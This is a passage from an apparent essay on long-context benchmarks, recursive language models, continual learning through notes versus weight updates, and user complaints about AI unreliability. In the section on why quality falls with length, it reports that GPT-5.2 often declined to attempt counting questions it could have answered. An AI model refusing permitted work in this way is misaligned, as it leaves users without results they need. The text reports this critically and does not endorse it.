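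Other designs replace the growing store with a fixed-size summary that the model updates after every token, so memory use stays the same however long the text gets. But the summary cannot hold an unlimited text word for word, so these models are weaker at recalling exact details. Developers often combine full attention in some layers with a method that uses less memory in the others. Leading companies rarely disclose which methods their models use, so it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from one of these memory-saving methods.

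### Five kinds of test

Tests of long-context use differ mainly in how much of the text the answer depends on. In rough order of difficulty, they are:

1. Finding one planted sentence. A tester hides "The code for the blue locker is 7316" in a thousand pages of unrelated essays and asks for the code. Researchers call this a needle in a haystack.
2. Finding a planted sentence that shares no words with the question. In a test called NoLiMa (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Matching words is no help, so the model has to connect the opera house with the city.
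3. Telling apart many similar items. In MRCR, the text is a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as "write a poem about tapirs", an example from Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025). The model might have to reproduce the sixth of eight tapir poems. Its score depends on how closely its copy matches the original.
4. Following links through a long list. GraphWalks gives the model a huge list of connections, such as "A links to F", and asks which items it can reach from A in exactly three steps. The score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it found.
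5. Adding up evidence from the whole text. In OOLONG, the model might get thousands of short questions, such as "What's the Olympic motto?" It has to decide whether each one calls for a person, a place, a number or something else, and then say which kind is the most common.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) keeps each decision the model has to make easy, so that a low score would reflect trouble combining the decisions. Half of the test uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many times the players rolled dice across several episodes. A count that is off by one earns 75% of the credit, and one that is off by ten earns about 6%.

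### Scores on finding and telling apart

In 2023, language models could miss information in the middle of even short texts, a weakness named after the paper *Lost in the Middle*. For that paper, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 20 passages, about 4,000 tokens in all, and asked a question that only one passage answered. The model was right about 76% of the time when that passage came first, 54% when it was tenth and 63% when it came last. With no passages, it was right 56% of the time.

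*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that models now reliably find single planted sentences in texts of more than a million tokens. Rewording the question made the task much harder for models from early 2025. On the NoLiMa benchmark, GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

The largest recent gains are on MRCR. The following scores are for the version with eight similar items:

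| Model | From about 256,000 tokens | Up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), those for Claude from allthings.how, and those for Sol and Astra from OpenAI. They are not strictly comparable because the GPT scores cover ranges of length (256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 512,000 to a million), while the other scores are each for a single length.

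Even so, models have improved greatly since 2023. Astra copies the right one of eight similar passages almost perfectly from a text more than a hundred times as long as the one GPT-3.5-Turbo failed on. Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the ongoing challenges, which seems right for finding and copying a passage.

### Scores on linking and adding up

GraphWalks is harder because each step depends on the one before. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1 over the same range. When asked only which items link directly to a given item, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. It could find individual links, so most of its lost points must come from chaining them together. R&D World warns that companies group GraphWalks texts by length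 in different ways, so scores from different companies' reports can't be compared directly.

OOLONG scores fall much faster. These are for the half of the test made from lists of short items:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 47% | 23% |

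All four models are about a year old or older, and their successors may do much better. But high MRCR scores don't guarantee that they will. Bertsch and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but scored far below the older GPT-5 on OOLONG.

### Advertised and usable length

A model's usable length is the most text it can take in and still answer well enough for a given purpose. This can be much shorter than the advertised window. For example, GPT-5 accepts 272,000 tokens of input, but if a user needs a score of at least 75% on the lists in the OOLONG benchmark, its usable length is a little over 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of the maximum.

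Zhang and colleagues argue that no single number can describe how much text a model can use, because the usable length depends on the task. As a text gets longer, the work grows faster for some tasks than for others. A model needs only one fact to find a particular sentence, whatever the length of the text, while counting the labels in a list takes twice as many decisions when the list is twice as long. In OOLONG-Pairs, their harder version of OOLONG, the model has to compare every item with every other, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the comparisons. GPT-5 scored 0.1% on it at 32,000 tokens, although the text fitted easily into its context window.

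Usable length can also shrink when a company updates a model. Claude Opus 4.7 was better at programming than Opus 4.6 and had the same advertised window, but its MRCR score at a million tokens was less than half as high. A cheaper model with a large window may also use it poorly. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a million tokens but scores only 54.0% at that length on Google's version of MRCR, according to Tabbit.

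A smaller context window can make a model look better than it is. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2's scores on planted-sentence tests looked nearly perfect, partly because its window ended at 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 has a window of a million tokens, and its scores dropped sharply beyond 256,000.

### Why quality falls with length

One proposed reason is that attention becomes diluted. The weights must add up to 1, so each additional token takes a little weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than all the rest. Softmax gives it about 22,000 times as much weight as any other token. It receives 96% of the total weight among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000, and 2% among a million.

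*State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) gives this kind of explanation and cites *Lost in the Middle* for it, but that experiment measured answers, not attention weights. Dilution also sets no fixed limit, because training can teach a model to separate relevant tokens more sharply. In the example, a lead of 17 points instead of 10 would bring the share at a million tokens back to 96%. Astra's MRCR scores suggest that such an improvement is possible.

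Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label next to each item in OOLONG to test whether models scored low because they were mislabelling the items. This raised the scores of four models by between 1 and 11 points, and the gains were no larger on long texts than on short ones. The models' main difficulty was therefore picking out the relevant items and counting them.

Some models also hit the output limit before they could answer, because they labelled the items one by one in their reasoning tokens. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64% of the questions for this reason, and Gemini 3 Pro gave none to 45%. Google has since raised the output limit to a million tokens for Gemini 4 Argon, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、新AI「Gemini 4 Argon」発表、出力100万トークンへ拡大* (2026). A higher limit may not be enough. With GPT-5-nano, a setting for more reasoning improved the scores on short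 lists but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

GPT-5.2 had a different problem, which was that it often refused to try. At 256,000 tokens it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right. GPT-5.2 did better by the standards of factual reliability, since it declined questions it would often have got wrong. But a refusal doesn't help a user who needs the count, and a short program could have done the counting.

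### Letting the model search its input with code

Zhang and colleagues let models write such programs. In their method, which they call a recursive language model, the long text never enters the model's context window as a whole:

1. The harness stores the text as a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only its length, its first few lines and instructions for getting at the rest.
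2. The model writes code to look at samples of the text and find out how it is organized.
3. It writes a loop that cuts the text into pieces and sends each piece to another model with a small question, such as "Which kind of answer does each of these 50 questions call for?"
4. The code saves the replies in variables and does the counting. Only a short extract of each result goes back into the first model's window.
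5. The model repeats these steps until it has an answer.

They tested this with GPT-5 coordinating the work and the cheaper GPT-5-mini reading the pieces. The table compares this method with three others. The third row shows OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that had the text in a file it could search.

| Method | Questions about code (up to 4.2 million tokens) | Questions across 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
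|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24% | 0% | 44% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 with compaction | 58% | 70.5% | 46% | 0.1% |
| OpenCode with a file | 64% | 94% | 52% | 4.8% |
| Recursive method | 62% | 91.3% | 56% | 58% |

On the first two tasks, OpenCode, which puts the text in a searchable file, did slightly better than the recursive method, so the gain there comes mostly from keeping the text outside the window and not from recursion. Only the recursive method made much progress on OOLONG-Pairs, and its score rose to 76% when Zhang and colleagues let the called models make further calls, up to three levels deep.

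The method was also fairly cheap. Answering a question across 1,000 documents cost $0.99 on average, while having GPT-5-mini read them all once would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. Some runs cost far more, usually when the model struggled to find an answer.

A bad first decision about how to divide the work also often lowers the method's score, and errors in the code can spread through the levels of calls. The open model Qwen3-Coder made more of these errors when it ran the method, and its OOLONG score fell from 48% with one level of calls to 26% with two. On a set of long reasoning problems, the method raised GPT-5.2's score in chess from 37% to 93% but lowered its score in mathematics from 26% to 6%. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32%.

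Ordinary retrieval is a poor substitute for reading the whole text when an answer depends on all of it. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool for the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read them directly, because a search returns only the best matches and so misses items that should be counted.

Later work builds the division of labour into the model. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model can output a special marker that pauses its current context and opens a new one containing only a smaller question. When it has the answer, it outputs another marker that closes the new context and adds the answer to the old one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the contexts as a stack in which the model sees only the top one.

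This also reduces the computation that attention requires. Ten contexts of 100,000 tokens each require about 50 billion comparisons in total, a tenth of what a single context of a million tokens requires. But the model can no longer directly compare passages in different contexts. The short answers must contain everything that the other parts need, and the model must choose what to include before it has read the whole text.

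### A step towards generality, or a larger desk?

Some people would regard flawless use of a huge context window as a step towards general intelligence, because the window is where current models take in anything new. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. With no change to the model's weights, its translations were nearly as good as those of a person who had studied the same material. On this view, a larger and more reliable window lets a model master larger new subjects, which is what Chollet's test of intelligence rewards. Such a window would also let a model notice that a clause on page 3 conflicts with a footnote on page 900, which people often miss.

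Others would say that a longer context window doesn't make a model reason any better, just as a larger desk may help a person work faster but not think better. Claude Opus 4.7's failure in the ARC-AGI-3 paint game supports this view, since both of the facts it needed were in its window. GPT-5 also already had full marks for reading long documents on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. And if people are generally intelligent with a working memory far smaller than a million tokens, window size cannot be what models lack.

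Zhang and colleagues' results further support this view. GPT-5 answered questions about 11 million tokens of text while holding only a small part of it in its context window at any time. People work similarly in a library, choosing which books to open and taking notes. A model that does this well has less need for a huge window.

The two views partly differ over what "flawless use" means. If it means finding and copying any passage, Astra can nearly do this already, and it still does not meet the work test or the human-profile test. If it means drawing every conclusion that the text supports, it includes most of what people mean by reasoning, and a model that could do it would be much closer to general intelligence. But that improvement should also show up on short texts, because it would not be mainly about length.

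The OOLONG scores give a rough estimate of how much length matters. GPT-5 lost 14 points out of 100 at 8,000 tokens, where length was hardly a problem, and another 39 by 128,000, so most of the loss came with greater length. But the longer lists also contained about 16 times as many items, and a person counting them without pen and paper would lose track too. A way to store and count the labels removes much of this difficulty, which fits a shortage of working space better than a missing kind of intelligence.

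Even a model that used its context window flawlessly could hold only a limited amount of text. Someone who reads for eight hours at 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, which would fill a million-token window in a little over six working days. A year of 240 such days comes to about 38 million tokens. At that pace, a model with a window ten times as large as today's would fill it in about three months, and would then need some other way to keep what it had learned.

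## Whether notes and stored files can replace lasting learning

A larger context window only delays the point at which a system must store what it has learned somewhere else. Current models' weights don't change while they work, so they store it as text. An agent can use on Friday what it learned on Monday only if it or its harness saved it.

People disagree about whether a language model that writes notes and reads them later is learning. If notes are a full substitute for lasting learning, an agent with good files should improve at a job over several months as a person does, including at tasks its notes don't cover.

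### Workers who never improve

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strong ability to cover for a weak one. They describe two:

- **A huge context window in place of lasting memory.** They object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.
- **Search in place of recall.** They think this hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably get at the facts in its weights, and it has no growing record of its own experience.

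Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions make it hard to say what would count as real memory. To earn points for lasting memory, a system might have to recall a grocery list or format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. An agent with well-kept notes could do both, and neither question specifies where the system must store the information. But the researchers say they want to find underlying abilities, not ways of compensating for missing ones, so a grader could refuse the points even for a correct answer.

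In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours on AI tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. The models did these jobs about half as well as Patel wanted and never got better. Patel's human editors improved by noticing their own mistakes and small things about the audience, without anyone having to design a training course for each part of their work.

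Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never played either. No student learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

Models improve within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model the new version, its next suggestions were better, but only until the session ended. Summaries preserved too little of what the model had learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary left out the reason for it. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that it is pointless for companies to train models on one office program after another if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

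*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel, argues that people would develop new ways of working that suit what models can already do, so models could transform the economy without lasting learning. That may well be right, but it only addresses economic effects. If an office had to reorganize around a model because it couldn't improve on the job, the model would still lack an ability that human workers have.

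The saxophone comparison is strongest for skills that nobody can put into words. It is weaker for skills that can be written as a computer program, including many in bookkeeping, because a saved program carries out the procedure exactly and the next session can run it without practice. A feel for what makes a video funny is much harder to save.

### Notebooks and whole systems

People also depend on writing. A doctor checks a patient's file before an appointment, and few lawyers could work without records. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he has written in it. An agent's files could meet the same conditions if the agent reliably gets the right note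 when it needs it.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a similar position on testing. They want to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, without prescribing how it stores the information. This fits their advice to test the system as a whole, and they point out that the human brain also has specialized parts that work together. But they also say a truly adaptive system should learn and retain new knowledge and skills, so an agent whose files failed to produce lasting improvement would still score badly.

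*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that an agent can learn through memory stored outside the weights, while the underlying model stays the same. It proposes an inner loop that updates the agent's memory as it works and an outer loop that uses the agent's results to improve how it manages that memory.

The notebook comparison leaves out the skill that people gain through experience. A doctor who keeps files for ten years also becomes a better doctor, and would still be one if the files were lost. Burnell and colleagues distinguish learning, which means acquiring knowledge or skill, from memory, which means keeping it. They also note that people can learn skills separately from facts. Some people with severe amnesia get better at tracing a shape in a mirror although they cannot remember practising. An agent with notes may have the opposite problem,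 because it can read a full account of its practice and still be no more skilled than before it practised.

### One model, two harnesses

The clearest evidence that stored information matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the games under two setups, with the same weights in both. Its standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI's settings also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacted long conversations.

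| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning preserved and compacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's settings, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to Astra's score. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher than in its best run on the standard harness. Runs with OpenAI's settings also cost less, at $17,000 to $24,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the standard harness. On games that Astra solved with both setups at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's settings.

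If "none" in the bottom row means that the model did no hidden reasoning, that run had little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a fuller record of the game.

OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

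OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm the effect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet accepts such settings as fair because OpenAI did not develop them for the games and anyone using its programming interface can turn them on. He acknowledges that scores are harder to compare when companies use different settings.

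These results show that much of the models' apparent inability to learn came from losing their earlier reasoning. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also seem slow to learn. Memory was not the only problem, since Claude Opus 4.7 failed the paint game with both of the facts it needed in view.

They also show why it matters whether people judge the model or the system. TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. But OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so most of its customers use something closer to that system. A reasonable rule would count general-purpose memory as part of the system and exclude task knowledge that people have added. By that rule, Astra's 99.9% counts, but the harness that Duke University researchers supplied with a game strategy does not.

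In a third test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, fight, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. Under the rule, these files count as Astra's own learning because it worked out their content itself. The result isn't comparable with the human scores, though, because the human players had neither a notepad nor a computer to program.

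All of this concerns memory within one task. The comparison doesn't test whether Astra plays its fiftieth game better because it played the previous 49.

### Three places to keep what a system learns

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes lasting learning with a formula that covers all the usual methods:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *s* is everything the harness stores, *e* is the latest experience, and *U* is the procedure that updates *θ*, *s* or both. Developers have three main options.

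When an agent stores what it learns in **files**, its weights stay fixed and only *s* changes. The agent saves facts, past cases, programs or "skills", which are written procedures that the harness loads when they seem relevant. People can read, correct and delete these files. But the harness has to find the right file each time, and that file then takes up space in the context window.

**Small add-ons to the weights.** The most common kind of add-on is called LoRA. A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model calculates with *W* + *BA*. Training changes only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many as *W*.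 A company could keep a separate add-on for each customer and remove it without changing the original model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a continually adjusted add-on of this kind as a possible form of real long-term memory.

Developers can update the model's weights by continuing ordinary training on new experience. This lets the model change the most and takes up no space in the context window. But the changes are the hardest to inspect or undo, and they can damage skills the model already has.

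### Why new learning overwrites old skill

Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one task and then another could erase what it had learned from the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and a model with two weights is enough to show how it happens.

Suppose the model multiplies its two inputs by the weights *a* and *b* and adds the results.

1. It has learned to answer 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Both weights are 1.
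2. A developer now trains it to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second input is 0, so *b* has no effect on the answer, and training changes only *a*, from 1 to 3.
3. The new answer is correct, but the old inputs now give 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

Setting *a* to 3 and *b* to −1 would get both answers right. Training doesn't find this solution because the old example is no longer in the data, so nothing pushes *b* down. Training would find it if the developer mixed some old examples in with the new ones, a remedy called replay. Other remedies penalize changes to weights that matter for old tasks, or add new weights for each new task.

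*A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues, 2026) found that new skills tend to compete with old ones for the same space in a model's weights, even though real models have billions of weights. Kallel and colleagues split each weight matrix into directions, each with a strength, and used a result from random matrix theory to estimate the range of strengths expected by chance. The directions with strengths outside that range mattered most. When the researchers undid the changes that new training had made to those directions, performance on old tasks partly recovered and performance on the new task got worse. Undoing an equal number of changes elsewhere had less effect. Protecting the directions outside the range during training reduced forgetting and still let the networks learn new tasks.

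Keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent forgetting, because agents can also overwrite useful files. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tested agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and skills as the work changes. The agents improved overall on most sequences of tasks, but those that adapted more readily also forgot more, because they made sweeping edits to instructions that all their tasks shared. In an extreme case reported in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026), agents adapted their harness to SWT-Bench, which is about writing tests that expose bugs, and could then solve almost none of the tasks in SWE-Bench, which is about fixing bugs.

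*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) traces forgetting in weights, skill collections, workflows and memory stores to updates designed only to improve performance on the latest work. Files have an advantage here because a harness can keep separate instructions for each kind of task and restore an old version. But someone has to build these functions into the harness, or the agent has to learn to manage its files this way.

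### What tests over many sessions found

Until 2026, most tests of agents started each task from scratch, so they could not show whether experience helped. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running each system with and without its accumulated experience. Its score, normalized gain, is the improvement divided by the largest possible improvement. If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 available points, so its normalized gain is 25%.

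In one of the six subjects, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the database changes, making some of what the agent learned wrong. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window and no special memory software, captured 25.4% of the possible gain across all the subjects. Giving the same model a notepad lowered the figure to 18.2%, and an expensive dedicated memory system reached only 8.6%. Agents often stuck with early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

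*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a job, with 120 series of five assignments in which an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one series, the agent lists the bug fixes that a chip design needs, then uses that list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, check the design's security and write to customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise failed work once, and completed 28 of the 120 series. These results show how well agents do connected work, but they don't show how much the agents learned, because the published results include no comparison with agents whose memory was wiped between series.

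*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested whether agents do worse when they keep everything from earlier tasks, by giving them up to 40 ordinary tasks in a single session. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their scores in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points. All three did less work per task, partly because they reused scripts they had written earlier.

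Reuse also spread mistakes. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and agents reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had fetched everything.

Froger and colleagues also tried a million-token context window on the coding tasks, which let agents keep far more of their history word for word. All three models did worse than they had with a 200,000-token window and summaries. Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower than it had in fresh sessions. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that a huge window is a poor replacement for memory, at least for models from early 2026.

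Froger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Meta model in long sessions that continued from one task to the next. On coding tasks unlike any in that training, the model lost 6.0 points when it worked in one continuous session, while a copy trained on single tasks lost 21.9 points. Handling accumulated experience is therefore partly a skill that developers can train in advance, even if the model's weights stay fixed while it works.

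### Notes against weights on the same tasks

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between files and weights. An agent works through 200 coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, based on 25 rules. Each rule recurs with new grids, so memorizing answers doesn't help. The agent is penalized one point for each wrong answer and each worked example it requests, and 16 points for a puzzle it never solves. Lenton and colleagues then stop all learning and test the agent on new puzzles with the same 25 rules and on 100 puzzles with rules it hasn't seen.

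The table shows how much each system saved compared with a copy whose memory was wiped before every puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model, and GLM-5.3 Flash is a stronger one.

| System | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with its own notes | none measurable | none measurable |
| GLM with its own notes | 25% | none measurable |
| GLM, told what to store | 74% | none measurable |
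| Qwen with GLM's notes, both told what to store | 34% | none measurable |
| Qwen with a trained add-on | 57% | 29% |

Notes worked well on familiar rules once people told the agent to write a program for each rule, check it, save it and reuse it. Without that advice, GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but the harness showed it only six notes at a time and selected them without information about the next puzzle. The model received the right note on 40 of 154 occasions. By Clark and Chalmers' standard, this notebook was not part of the agent's memory, because the agent usually couldn't see the note it needed.

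The last two rows come closest to answering the main question, because GLM taught Qwen in both. When GLM passed on its knowledge as notes and programs, Qwen improved only on rules that the notes covered. When Lenton and colleagues instead trained a LoRA add-on to make Qwen imitate GLM's moves, Qwen also improved on rules that neither model had encountered during the 200 puzzles.

Part of the second gain came from learning to use the harness. Untrained, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 with a much simpler setup. After training it solved between 47 and 52, well above both earlier scores, so it had also learned something about the puzzles. But the method needs a stronger model as a teacher, and a person learning a job usually improves without copying someone else's every move. Lenton and colleagues also used relatively small models for most of the experiments. A leading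 model might write more general notes and use them better.

### What companies have released

The memory products of late 2026 mostly store memories in files. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex follow fixed procedures for saving memories and skills, though the agent can choose what to keep. Neither procedure retrains the model on what it learned from a user.

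Privacy is one reason for companies to be cautious about lasting learning. Lenton and colleagues warn that if a single set of weights learned from everyone, one user's information could reach another. A company can delete a file when a customer asks, but removing one customer's information from billions of weights is much harder. An update that improves the model for some users could also make it worse for others.

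Shared learning would also have a large advantage over human learning. Patel points out that copies of a model could pool their experience, so a single system could in effect learn every job at once. Continual-ARC offers a little evidence for this. When the add-on learned from two users with different puzzles, its saving on new rules rose from 29% to 40%. With four users the saving was 39%, so the extra experience did not increase it further.

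### A result that would settle the matter

Patel's test is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands the channel and its audience as well as a person would after the same time. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn this way in any white-collar job by 2032. The test is good, but it needs a comparison that separates what the model learned from what it could already do.

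One way to do this would be to give the same job to four groups for six months:

- a leading model whose memory is wiped every evening
- the same model with files that it manages itself, without advice about what to store
- the same model with files and regular updates to its weights
- newly hired people, who may keep notes

Every month, all four would do familiar tasks with new details, unfamiliar tasks from the same line of work, and some tasks from the first week. The employer would also change a few rules partway through, to see which of the four stopped applying the old ones. Comparing the others with the model that starts afresh each day would show how much of their performance was there from the beginning.

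If the model with files improved about as much as the new employees on the unfamiliar tasks, and kept its earlier skills, then notes would be another way to have the ability to learn. If it improved only on tasks that its notes covered, while the employees also improved on the unfamiliar ones, it would lack an ability that the employees have. The results from the group with updated weights would then show whether changing the weights supplies that ability. Continual-ARC suggests that an ability is missing, but it tested mostly small models on puzzles and had no human group.

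If stored files worked as a substitute for lasting learning, an employer deciding whether the system could replace a person would have no reason to care where its knowledge was kept. Someone who thinks that memory has to be inside the model could still call the files a workaround.

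## Which practical limits would remain

A system that remembered everything could still set unreasonable prices, misread photographs or be refused a bank account. Users of AI complain most about unreliability, including wrong answers, but many of agents' costliest failures in running real businesses have other causes.

### What users complain about

The largest set of interviews is in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. Participants said what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

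Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of people. It covers false statements, fake citations and the effort of checking. The next most common concerns were jobs and the economy (22.3%), the loss of human autonomy (21.9%) and the decline of people's own thinking (16.3%). Fewer people worried that AI was too restricted (11.7%) or too agreeable (10.8%). People could raise several concerns and raised 2.3 on average.

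Forgetting is not one of the 13 main categories. This is only weak evidence that forgetting doesn't bother people, because the question was about how AI might develop, not about daily annoyances. Someone whose assistant forgot an instruction might also call it unreliable rather than forgetful.

People's own experiences are more informative. Across the whole interview, 37% of people described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of them had experienced it themselves. Only 22% said AI helped them make better decisions. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves, although lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decisions. About 18% of people thought the time AI saved was partly an illusion, for example because they had to check its work, and almost all of them spoke from experience.

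These users had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, so the general public may be less forgiving. They were also describing 2025 models, which made more false statements than the best models do now.

Studies of people at work have found similar problems. Anthropic used the same interviewer with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, and trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the scientists' interviews. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 66% were frustrated by AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite", the most common complaint, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took too long.

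An answer can be almost right without containing a false fact. For example, a program may fail on an empty file even if the model knew everything relevant about the programming language. Improving factual accuracy would therefore resolve only part of the leading complaint. It would do little for the next two and might make them worse, since an accurate system can more easily replace a worker. The complaints about restriction and agreeableness also conflict, because making a model push back more will annoy some of the people who already find it too cautious.

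### How graders describe failed work

Two of the job-based tests included an analysis of what went wrong. At its release in 2025, the Remote Labor Index reported poor quality in about 46% of the failed projects, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18%, and files that contradicted each other in 15%. Some projects had several faults. For GDPval, OpenAI asked graders why they had preferred the human expert's work. Most models lost mainly because they hadn't fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost more often because of formatting.

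These categories describe faults in the finished work, not what caused them. A video might be missing because the model lost track of the instruction, had no program that could make one, or never checked the folder before delivering.

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether each failure would still have happened if the model had known every recorded fact and used every word it was given. The test has to exclude unrecorded facts, such as what the client secretly wanted or how customers would react to a price. Knowing those would prevent almost every failure, but better factual recall could not provide them.

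Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes an example in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. The older model should have asked too, because the answer wasn't in the prompt or in any reference book.

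### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real settings, has published unusually detailed information about one deployment. The company began with vending machines. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes. In a launch post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, Andon Labs later wrote that vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models.

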